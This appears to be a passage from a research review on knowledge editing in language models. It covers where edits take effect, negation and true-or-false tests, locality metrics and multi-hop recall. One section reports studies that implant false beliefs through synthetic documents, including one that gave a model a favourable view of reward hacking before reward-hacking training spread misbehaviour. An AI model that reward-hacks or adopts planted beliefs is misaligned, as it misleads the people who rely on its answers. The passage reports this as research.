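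*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts in another model of this type, LongCat-Flash-Lite, by changing only the memory. Different wordings of a fact look up different vectors, so the method has the model write several rewordings. It then searches for one change $\delta$ to the memory's contribution at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer for every rewording, much as ROME searches for a new value.

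The remaining problem is how to divide the change among vectors that other sentences also use. Let the matrix $A$ record which wording looks up which vector, let the rows of $B$ hold the required changes, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ hold a penalty for each vector, larger for short and common runs of tokens. If the memory simply adds its vectors together, the best updates are

$$U = (A^T A + \Lambda)^{-1} A^T B$$

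Suppose two wordings each need a total change of 1. Both look up the same common vector, and each also looks up a rare vector of its own. With a penalty of 0.1 on all three, the common vector changes by 0.65 and each rare one by 0.32. If the penalty on the common vector rises to 2, it changes by only 0.08, and each rare one changes by 0.83. Each wording still gets 0.92 of the change, but other sentences that use the common vector are affected much less.

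After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the efficacy score was 99.5% and the paraphrase score 97.0%, while the neighbourhood score had fallen from 86.8% to 85.2%. MoEEdit, which edits the model's ordinary layers, scored 99.1%, 67.1% and 63.5% on the same three measures. On questions that chain several facts, the edited memory was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning, but similar to ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps trigger lookups of the facts they mention.

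To check that the new answers depend on the edited vectors, the researchers switched off the updates belonging to one fact. The new answer mostly disappeared, almost as if they had switched off every update. Switching off the same number of other updates, for runs of the same length, had no effect. This is strong evidence of where the edit is, but much weaker evidence of where the old fact was. Once the updates were off, the model went back to favouring the old answer, which could come from the old memory vectors, the ordinary layers or both. A new vector in the memory might outweigh what the ordinary layers contribute, as in the override account.

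The memory also separates facts less than its design suggests, because different facts share vectors. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the question looked up an edited vector. Half of the failures on reworded questions came from the roughly 2% of rewordings that looked up none of the vectors edited for their fact.

### Why a planted layout may differ from a learned one

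A transformer can evidently store some kinds of knowledge in a small region that its developers choose, which they can then delete or rewrite with little damage elsewhere. This may be enough for developers who can decide how to train a model. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that confining sensitive data to particular weights from the start may be better than looking for it later.

In each case, though, the researchers or the architecture determined where information was stored. In ordinary training, each example can update every weight in a standard transformer, and the usual objective rewards correct predictions regardless of where the model stores the information it needs to make them. The planting experiments suggest that the location hardly matters, since Chang and colleagues drew a new random set of neurons for each sentence and the models still memorised the sentences. The location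 of a planted sentence is therefore no evidence that ordinary training would have stored it there.

Two of the results suggest that training has some tendency to keep things separate on its own. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly trained the region that already handled Spanish, although labelled examples had to establish that region first. Lepori and colleagues did not establish regions in advance, yet some of their networks still developed a separate part for one rule while spreading another more widely. Those networks were small and learned a single task, and it is still unknown whether a language model also stores some facts separately and spreads others more widely.

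## Whether an edit changes the fact or only the answer

Researchers don't know where an ordinary model stores a fact, but they can test an edit by questioning the edited model more thoroughly. If the edit changed the fact, the model should answer correctly however the question is asked, but if it only attached a new word to a name, the model should fail on questions where that word is not the right answer. The standard paraphrase score can't separate the two cases, because the new word is the right answer to every paraphrase.

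### Negating the edit and the question

Liu and colleagues, who compared edits to adversarial attacks, ran this kind of test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used nine editing methods from the same family as ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. For each fact, they combined two versions of the edit with two versions of the question:

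1. They edit the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and ask it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is".
2. They make the same edit, but the question ends in "is not".
3. They edit the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and the question also ends in "is not".
4. They make this negated edit, but the question ends in "is".

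"English" fits the edit in the first and third cases and contradicts it in the second and fourth. The table shows what percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers after MEMIT edits were exactly the new word.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
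| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods gave similar results. On CounterFact, all nine produced the new word after "is not" in 67 to 77% of cases. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, mostly with lower scores.

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset, but WikiCounterfact is an exception. After an ordinary edit with any of the methods, Llama 3 produced the new word on at most 8.2% of the dataset's negated questions, and Qwen2.5 on at most 14.8%. The result also depends on the measure, because the new word was still more probable than the old one on 76 to 81% of these questions in Llama 3.

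The paper reports no results for unedited models on the negated questions. An unedited model might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", since that is true, so the edit may not have caused some of the apparent failures in the second case. The fourth case is harder to explain this way, because an unedited model would normally answer the plain question with "French", yet an edit stating that her language is not English usually made the model answer "English".

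### Asking whether the new fact is true

In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the model the whole statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told it to reply with "True" or "False". The correct reply after the edit is "True", so the model can't pass by repeating "English".

After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts but called only 64.6% of the statements true. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. On MQuAKE, the models called even fewer statements true. Llama 3 gave the new answer to 96.7% of the ordinary prompts and called 32.8% of the statements true, while the figures for Qwen2.5 were 69.9% and 14.9%. AlphaEdit had the best result on CounterFact, where Llama 3 called 76.5% of the statements true after its edits, but Qwen2.5 called only 31.2% true.

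These scores are probably too low because of how the researchers selected statements. They left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that it called true before and false afterwards, which count as failures. The test can also make scores too high. "True" is always the correct reply, so an edit that made the model call everything true would get a perfect score. This might explain why, after edits with the EMMET method on MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 called 74.1% of the statements true but gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the ordinary prompts.

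### What the editing objective rewards

Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the objective that these methods share. Leaving aside the terms that protect other facts, the methods look for a change $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|(W + \Delta)k_i - m_i\|$$

Here $k_i$ is the layer's activity at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux", and $m_i$ is an output that makes the model continue with "English". The rest of the sentence affects the result only through the search for $m_i$. A direct link between the name and the word "English" fully satisfies this objective, because the objective includes no case where the model should not produce "English".

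The model processes "Darrieux" before "is" or "is not", so the edited matrix receives the same key and returns the same vector in both cases. Only later processing can take the negation into account. But the same holds for a fact the model learned in training, if it retrieves that fact at the name, so the position of the edit can't fully explain the problem.

The strength of the edit may also matter. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that GPT-2 XL gave the original objects of 1,000 facts an average probability of 0.045, but gave the new objects 0.87 after ROME edits. With a probability this high, the model might still give the new object after a "not" that would have changed its answer for an ordinary fact, though Holmov and colleagues did not test negation.

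### How deeply an implanted fact takes hold

Could a different kind of training do better? Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model treat a false statement as true. They call the result deep if it resembles knowledge from ordinary training in three respects:

- Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. If the false fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers might ask for the code of a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
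- Robustness means that the fact survives a challenge. The researchers tell the model that its recent training included something false, ask it to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, or have a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- Internal representation concerns the hidden states. The researchers train a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then check how it classifies the implanted fact.

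One study implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. Some of the facts were plausible news from after the end of the model's training data, while others were blatantly wrong, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The first method was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, applied to a longer description of each fact that had been split into single-sentence claims. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume the fact is true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

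Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often installing one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Models trained on synthetic documents used most of the false facts in related tasks and kept to them when challenged. Their answers were also consistent with the false facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were in English.

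The blatant falsehoods held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. But longer reasoning had little effect on the six facts the researchers tested in Qwen3 32B, even when they told the model to look for contradictions.

The standard probe classified most facts from prompts and most from synthetic documents as true, so it doesn't distinguish the two methods, even though the model dropped the prompted facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained stricter probes to detect implanted falsehoods and tested them on facts left out of the probes' training. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every document-trained fact about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe that detects a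 fact might be responding to traces of the unusual training, so detection doesn't prove that the model represents the fact as false.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for fact triples but had to install stories several paragraphs long. Short claims such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lacked the context to link them together, while longer ones made the activity that AlphaEdit uses as a key less distinct. Giving it more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. But the negation and true-or-false tests use simple triples, so complexity can't explain all the failures of narrow edits.

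Synthetic documents also have limits, because a fact implanted with them can pass the behavioural tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used them to give a model a favourable view of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The model described reward hacking positively even under adversarial questioning. But when it was later trained on examples of reward hacking, misbehaviour spread to other areas more strongly than in the original model. The spread should have been weaker if the model had fully adopted the new view.

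*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompts with synthetic documents by training a model on documents that agree with facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the facts were easier to overturn in a long argument than facts taught by ordinary synthetic document training.

### Varied documents or more weights

Synthetic document training differs from AlphaEdit in what the model learns from and which weights can change. Two further experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that the documents contribute more to its advantage than the wider choice of weights does. If the advantage had come mainly from changing more weights, that would have suggested that a well-integrated fact has to occupy many places in the model.

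The first experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did with more varied documents, but used the fact much less in answering indirect ones. The amount of text and the method of changing the weights were the same, so the variety of the documents must explain the difference.

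The second experiment reduced the update to each trained matrix from the usual rank of 64 to rank one, the algebraic form that ROME uses. The fact then took hold much more weakly after one pass through the documents, but strongly after ten. A very restricted change to each matrix can therefore be enough if the training is long and varied.

Neither experiment shows that changing one matrix would be enough, because rank-one updates to many matrices can affect layers throughout the model. A more direct test would use the same documents but allow changes only to the matrix that ROME edits. If this worked, a well-integrated fact would not need to be stored in several places. If it failed, integrating a new fact might require changes in several places, but this wouldn't show that the old fact was stored in them.

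### Whether the neighbourhood score detects damage

To show that an edit is precise, researchers must show that other facts stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the usual scores are poor evidence of this.

One problem is that the datasets contain answers that the model never gave, so a mismatch after an edit doesn't always mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge. An unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset on only 33% of 2,000 preservation questions from zsRE, and on 51% for CounterFact.

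Some tests also give a model credit for tokens it can guess from the preceding words. For an answer such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the usual zsRE test gives the model the correct words so far and checks whether it predicts the next token. After "Massachusetts", a model may predict "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question. Llama 3 predicted 37.6% of the tokens correctly on zsRE questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 40.6% on those it had answered correctly.

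Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after the edit. Their simplest measure is the share of unrelated prompts for which the most probable next token stays the same. They tested it by varying the penalty that MEMIT places on changes to other facts. When they weakened this penalty by a factor of 10,000 in Llama 3, the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

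The new measure, which is based on the top token, also ranks editing methods more consistently across datasets. Its rankings on CounterFact and zsRE had a Kendall's τ of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For rankings based on the usual scores, τ averaged 0.10.

The neighbourhood score can still detect large changes in some models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as the penalty weakened. A model can begin the same answer in several ways, so a different top token doesn't necessarily mean it has lost the fact. The new measure is therefore better at showing how much an edit disturbs the model than whether a particular fact has survived.

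### Damage after a thousand edits

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, looked for damage that none of the standard scores measure. Many deployed models answer from retrieved documents as well as from their weights, so they have to weigh the two when they disagree. Anand took facts that the edits had not touched, added a passage to the prompt that supported a rival answer, and calculated

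$$M = \log P(\text{rival answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

The value is positive when the model favours the passage and negative when it favours its own memory, and its size, the margin, shows how strongly. In a reliable system, decisions with larger margins should be correct more often.

After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%. But the spread of its margins on false passages shrank by 38%, and a large margin became a less reliable sign of a correct decision. Random changes to the weights harmed this reliability less, even when they were severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.25%. The edits also lowered the model's accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4% when it had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents.

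Other combinations of model and method suffered more general damage. Three of the five that Anand tried fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Edit success remained at 100% throughout, and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. The incoherent texts that Suresh and Hariharan reported had already shown that a damaged model can still get good editing scores.

AlphaEdit was one of the methods that failed in Qwen2.5, but its result depended on the order of the edits. The same 1,000 edits in three different orders gave MMLU scores of 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%. Using batches of 200 edits instead of 100 raised the first score to 57.5%. Anand also used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which directions AlphaEdit should protect, and this may have put it at a disadvantage.

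To find the source of the damage, Anand saved MEMIT's changes to five layers and applied them separately. No single layer's change noticeably affected the spread of the margins, but leaving out any one of the five undid about half of the damage. Testing the changes only one layer at a time would have found nothing, even with just five changed matrices to check. An edit's effect can therefore depend on several layers together, whether or not the original fact did.

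### Old answers that return

If an edit replaces a fact, the old answer should be gone. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited Llama 3 8B that correctly names the new U.S. president but reverts to the old answer when the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The paper reports that attention in later layers moves information about the old answer to the end of the prompt. But the added question names the old president, so the model may simply be repeating the name.

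Holmov and colleagues restored original answers by training a single mask that sets certain entries of the edited matrix to zero. They tested it on edits it had not seen. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the original object for only 0.2% of facts. With 10% of the entries set to zero, it did so for 82% of the unseen edits. Because the mask was the same for every fact, the answers must have come from the model. They conclude that edits suppress the old fact by writing a strong signal that draws attention in later layers.

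Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers from edited models without changing any weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors to put before every prompt. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's first choice for 80% of the facts not used to train the prefix. A prefix made of ordinary tokens restored 49%. The same approach raised recall in unedited models by a relative 54%, so it may partly work by helping recall in general.

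These results are strong evidence that edits leave much of the old knowledge in the model, but not that it was stored outside the edit site. ROME only adds a term to the old matrix, so most of the matrix's original content is still available. The mask may disrupt the added term, and the prefix may change the activity at the subject's name so that it no longer matches the edited key. Either way, the old answer could come from the edited matrix or from another layer.

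### A fault in the objective or in the site

A defender of localisation could reasonably reply that the editor changed the right place but wrote the wrong thing there. An objective that rewards only "English" after "Darrieux" could cause the negation failures even if the edit is made where the fact is stored. The experiments with varied documents also suggest that better training material can prevent some shallow edits.

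The choice of edit site may still contribute. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing deeper attention and MLP layers can work better than editing early MLP layers. But the earlier comparisons of edit sites showed that a better result at one site doesn't establish that the model stored the fact there.

The reply also weakens the original argument for localisation. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success on paraphrases and neighbouring facts as evidence that middle MLP layers store the associations. If an edit can succeed in this way by tying a word to a name, its success is weak evidence of storage, just as the failures are weak evidence against it.

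The recovery experiments suggest a more informative test, in which researchers would try to bring back the old answer while switching off the edited layer's contribution at the subject's name. If the answer still returned, the model must be able to retrieve the fact from somewhere else. If it didn't, the layer would be necessary for that route to the answer, though it might only pass on information from earlier layers.

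## Two-step questions after one fact has been edited

Another way to test what an edit changed is to ask questions that depend on the fact without naming its subject. If a model stores the capital of Spain in one place and always retrieves it from there, editing that entry should change every answer that depends on it, including the answer to "What is the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" This is a harder test than a paraphrase, which still names Spain, because the model has to work out the country and then use the new fact.

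The prediction assumes that the model stores the fact in one place and that every computation using the fact reads it from there. A model that stores the fact in one place may still fail if it identifies the country as Spain only in layers after the one where the fact is stored.

### Recalling an edit and using it

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of questions about chains of two to four facts from the public database Wikidata. One question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Two edits change this chain by making the engineer James Watt WALL-E's creator and moving his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing.

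| Edits made | Creator of WALL-E | Creator's employer | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Andrew Stanton | Pixar | Emeryville |
| Creator only | James Watt | University of Glasgow | Glasgow |
| Creator and headquarters | James Watt | University of Glasgow | Beijing |

The first edit doesn't mention the university, so the model has to recall Watt's employer from what it learned in training. The second edit is about the university, which the question doesn't name. The wrong answer "Emeryville" suggests that the model still relied on the old creator, while "Glasgow", also wrong, suggests that it used the first edit but not the second.

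Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. One part of the dataset, MQuAKE-CF, has up to four invented edits per chain. The other, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British prime minister. The table shows percentages for GPT-J when edits are made for one question at a time.

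| Dataset and method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Chain questions answered | Chain questions answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF, no edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MQuAKE-CF, MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MQuAKE-CF, MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MQuAKE-T, no edit | – | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
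| MQuAKE-T, MEND | 99.0 | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| MQuAKE-T, ROME | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MQuAKE-T, MEMIT | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

After ROME and MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every real-world change but could use almost none of them to answer two-step questions. The right comparison is with the unedited model, which answered only 40.5% of the MQuAKE-CF questions even though it could recall every fact involved. GPT-J was already unreliable at combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step, so only the drop from that level is evidence against the edits. That drop is still very large.

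*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second test, RippleEdits. It covers several consequences of an edit, two of which involve composition. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should change its answers about the professions of Prince's siblings, where the edited fact comes first in the chain, and about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, where it comes second. The edit can be called a first-step edit in the first case and a second-step edit in the second.

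Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could recall, and only test questions that it had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, GPT-2 XL answered 37.9% of the first kind of question and 37.7% of the second after ROME edits, 35.3% and 39.1% after MEMIT edits, and 17.0% and 13.6% after MEND edits. Every method scored at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", so the low scores can't be explained by edits working only for one exact spelling of a name.

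They also sorted 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The models still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, they gave another wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown". The several-places and override accounts explain failures in which the old fact resurfaces, so they leave most of these failures unexplained. The sample covers all the types of consequence in RippleEdits, though, so the proportion may differ for composition alone.

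### How the depth of an edit affects each step

The position of the edited fact in the chain made little difference in GPT-2 XL but a large one in GPT-J. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, used PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT that edits early MLP layers. GPT-J answered 64.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, and 2.9% when it was the second.

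One might expect the opposite result from a model that has only learned to produce a word, because the trained word is the correct answer only when the edited fact is the one used in the second step.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often GPT-J gave the old answer on the full set of 3,000 MQuAKE-CF questions. For chains in which the edited facts come late, the edits reduced this rate only slightly, from 44.3% to 41.9%.

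Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which GPT-J processes a two-step question. At each layer, they read out which words the hidden state at the end of the question favoured. The bridge entity was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Methods such as MEMIT edit layers 3 to 8, which the model has already passed by the time "Spain" becomes prominent in that hidden state. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found a comparable pattern in GPT-2 Large, where MLP layers 17 to 22 of 36, as well as the early layers, contributed noticeably to two-step answers.

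A competing explanation is that the edit fails because it stores its new value under the activity that the name "Spain" produces, and the question about Picasso doesn't contain that name. In that case, a shortcut from name to word would fail at any layer. If timing matters instead, second-step edits should do better in later layers, where the model has already identified the bridge.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* applied ROME's edit at different layers of GPT-J. It used 240 questions for first-step edits and 359 for second-step edits, with a prompt that discouraged written reasoning. The neighbourhood score was measured separately, on 100 CounterFact edits. All scores are percentages.

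| Layers edited | Two-step questions, first-step edit | Two-step questions, second-step edit | Average | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 38.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

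With single-layer edits, first-step questions get worse with depth and second-step questions get better. The paper names three patterns of failure behind these numbers.

The first, "hopping too late", is that the model has already passed the edited layer when it works out the bridge.

Second, deep edits generalise badly. When second-step edits moved from layer 5 to layer 20, accuracy on rewordings of the edited fact itself fell from 79.7% to 28.1%. Part of the reason is that the keys, meaning the activity at the subject's name, differ more between wordings at deeper layers. Their average cosine similarity between two wordings was about 0.80 at layer 5 but only about 0.50 at layer 25. The drop in accuracy on rewordings also makes the benefit of depth look smaller. As a share of the model's accuracy on rewordings, its success on two-step questions rose from about 5% at layer 5 to about 36%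 at layer 20.

The third pattern affects first-step edits. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. Asked which country the tallest building is in, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". When the researchers removed the intermediate answer from the candidates, the number of correct answers after layer 5 edits rose from 85 to 121. In the unedited model, it rose only from 121 to 125. In many cases the edited model had evidently found the correct answer, but the edit had made the intermediate answer rank above it.

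Methods that edit late layers have the opposite weakness. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared ROME with WISE, which adds edited weights to a late layer and switches them on for relevant inputs. ROME did worse on second-step edits and WISE on first-step edits. A late edit can't help if the model has already retrieved the old first fact and used it in the second step.

### Writing the new fact in more places

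A model may need a fact in its early or late layers to answer a question, so one remedy is to write the fact into several layers. The ROME study calls this Redundant Editing. It computes a separate ROME edit for each layer and loads all the edited layers into one model. With six layers, average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

The whole gain came from second-step edits, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. First-step accuracy fell by five points. The neighbourhood score fell sharply to 17.0%, meaning the model now rated the new object as more likely for 83% of the facts about similar subjects. The model's free-form text also became very repetitive.

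This damage could also explain the gain. After an edit that puts the Burj Khalifa in Spain, "Spain" is the correct answer to the two-step question. But a model that says "Spain" about almost any building would also get it right, without combining the two facts. Asking about the second-tallest building as well would test this. If the model still answers "Spain", the extra edits have taught it to say "Spain" about buildings in general, not to use the edited fact.

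Zhang and colleagues' more selective method, IFMET, first edits the early layers with a direct statement, such as "The capital city of Spain is", followed by the new capital, Hartford. It then edits deeper MLP layers with a two-step version, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On the 3,000 MQuAKE-CF questions, accuracy rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET, and from 17.0% to 31.0% when the models wrote out their steps. When the edited fact came late in the chain, accuracy without written steps rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

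They tested which part of the method mattered by removing or changing one part at a time on a smaller set of questions.

| Early layers edited with | Deeper layers edited with | Chain questions (%) | Direct questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Not edited | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| Direct and two-step statements | Not edited | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| Direct statement | Direct statement | 17.7 | 100.0 |
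| Not edited | Two-step statement | 23.1 | 66.6 |
| Direct statement | Two-step statement | 28.4 | 99.6 |

Editing deeper layers or using the two-step statement does little alone. A plausible reason is that an edit takes effect only when the layer's activity resembles the activity used to write it. At the end of a two-step question, the activity may be quite different from that for a direct statement. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two-step statements from facts in MQuAKE, so some may resemble the test questions.

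Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose the layers by attribution. They distinguish value neurons, which make the answer more probable, from query neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers. If $h$ is the hidden state before a neuron's contribution $v$, and $w$ is the answer, the importance of a value neuron is

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

A query neuron's score is the product $v \cdot k$, where $k$ is the key of the value neuron it might activate. ACE ranks layers by the sum of their neurons' scores, then uses PMET to edit the highest-ranked query and value layers.

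Yang and colleagues tested ACE on MQuAKE questions that the unedited models almost always answered correctly, using prompts that included examples of written reasoning. ACE scored 58.2% in Qwen3 8B and 46.5% in GPT-J. They emphasize ACE's lead over PMET, which was 37.5 points in Qwen3 and 9.4 points in GPT-J. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller, about 29 points over ROME (28.8%) in Qwen3 and 8 points over MEMIT (38.6%) in GPT-J. On GPT-J questions with only one edited fact, MEMIT beat ACE, 64.3% to 45.3%.

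When the researchers skipped editing the top three query layers, average accuracy fell by a relative 17% in GPT-J and 22% in Qwen3. Skipping the top two value layers reduced it by 27% and 40%. These layers clearly contribute to the edit, but skipping them also makes the total change smaller. To show that attribution finds special sites, ACE would have to outperform edits to the same number of randomly chosen layers, a test that the probed attention heads failed in Wang and Veitch's experiment. The layer numbers are also doubtful, because Yang and colleagues place GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers.

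### Training on text that requires the fact

Yao and colleagues leave the choice of layers to training and design the text instead. Suppose a person's citizenship changes from Switzerland to Japan. Their method, CaKE, generates plain statements of the new fact and two kinds of puzzle:

- Three people wear red, blue and green, and the edited person wears green. What is the country of citizenship of the person in green? The model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, so it needs the fact late in the computation.
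- A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. On which page does the edited person's country appear? Here the model needs the fact early, because it has to do something further with it.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't reveal answers to the test questions. CaKE then trains the model on this text with LoRA, adding small trainable updates to weight matrices in all layers.

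The table compares accuracy in Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The IFMET scores come from Yao and colleagues' own version of that method.

| Method | MQuAKE-CF | MQuAKE-T |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 46.1 |
| LoRA on the bare facts | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 81.4 |

The two LoRA rows are the most useful comparison. LoRA on the bare facts did much worse than CaKE on invented edits, which suggests that LoRA training isn't enough unless the text also makes the model use the fact at different stages. Slocum and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about varied documents. CaKE's advantage was smaller in Llama 3 70B, where it scored 65.4% on MQuAKE-CF and LoRA on the bare facts scored 53.2%.

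But the unedited 8B model had scored only 27.0% on MQuAKE-CF, so it combined facts better after CaKE than before any editing. Training on the puzzles probably made it better at two-step questions in general, so part of CaKE's gain may be unrelated to how well the model integrated the particular facts.

### Separate copies or better timing

Writing a fact in several places may help for one of two reasons. The model may have had separate copies for separate uses, an early one for direct questions and a deeper one for second steps, and an ordinary edit changes only the early one. Or the extra edits may just make the new answer available earlier or later in the computation, whether or not those layers held the old fact.

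The best evidence for separate copies is that models still give the old answer almost as often as before when the edited fact comes late in the chain. Something other than the edited activity must be producing those answers. Zhang and colleagues believe it is the deeper MLP layers. They altered the output of these layers to favour the bridge entity less, and found that the same output then favoured the answer less too. However, they measured this effect on the same vector they had altered, before the model did any further computation, so the result might show only that the model's output vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid" overlap.

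A model might also give the old answer by simple word association. "Barcelona" and "Madrid" often occur together, so it might name Madrid as the capital of Barcelona's country without identifying Spain. Yao and colleagues filtered out such cases when they analysed how models answer two-step questions, but the MQuAKE scores may include them.

Other results fit the timing explanation better. In the IFMET experiment, editing only the deeper layers with a two-step statement also changed 66.6% of direct answers, so the deeper site doesn't serve second steps exclusively. And if GPT-J had one early copy and one late copy, a ROME edit in each region should have gone a long way. Editing layers 5 and 20 together gave 6.4% on second-step edits, less than layer 20 alone. (This is weak evidence, because the late copy might lie in another layer, and ROME edits at layer 20 generalise badly.)

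Results from putting the new fact in the prompt support the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues did not change the weights, but began the prompt with a phrase such as "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over all the consequences they tested, this outscored ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 points in LLaMA. Attention can draw on a sentence in the prompt at every layer, so the new fact is available at whichever layer the model uses it.

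A better test would remove the old fact from an unedited model, separately at each depth. More insertions won't settle whether the model holds two copies, because a strong enough insertion can override whatever a layer held before. If there are two copies, suppressing what the deeper layers contribute about Spain's capital should remove "Madrid" from the answer about Picasso but leave the answer to the direct question intact. Suppressing the early contribution should do the opposite. If the extra edits only improve timing, this double dissociation should not appear. The experimenter would also need to suppress equally large contributions at other deep layers, and check that the model can still identify Picasso's country.

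### When the model writes out the steps

Timing matters much less if a model can write down the intermediate answer. Once it has written "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", it processes "Spain" as part of the text, starting from the first layer. The second step then resembles a direct question, and the right name is already available when the computation reaches the edited layer.

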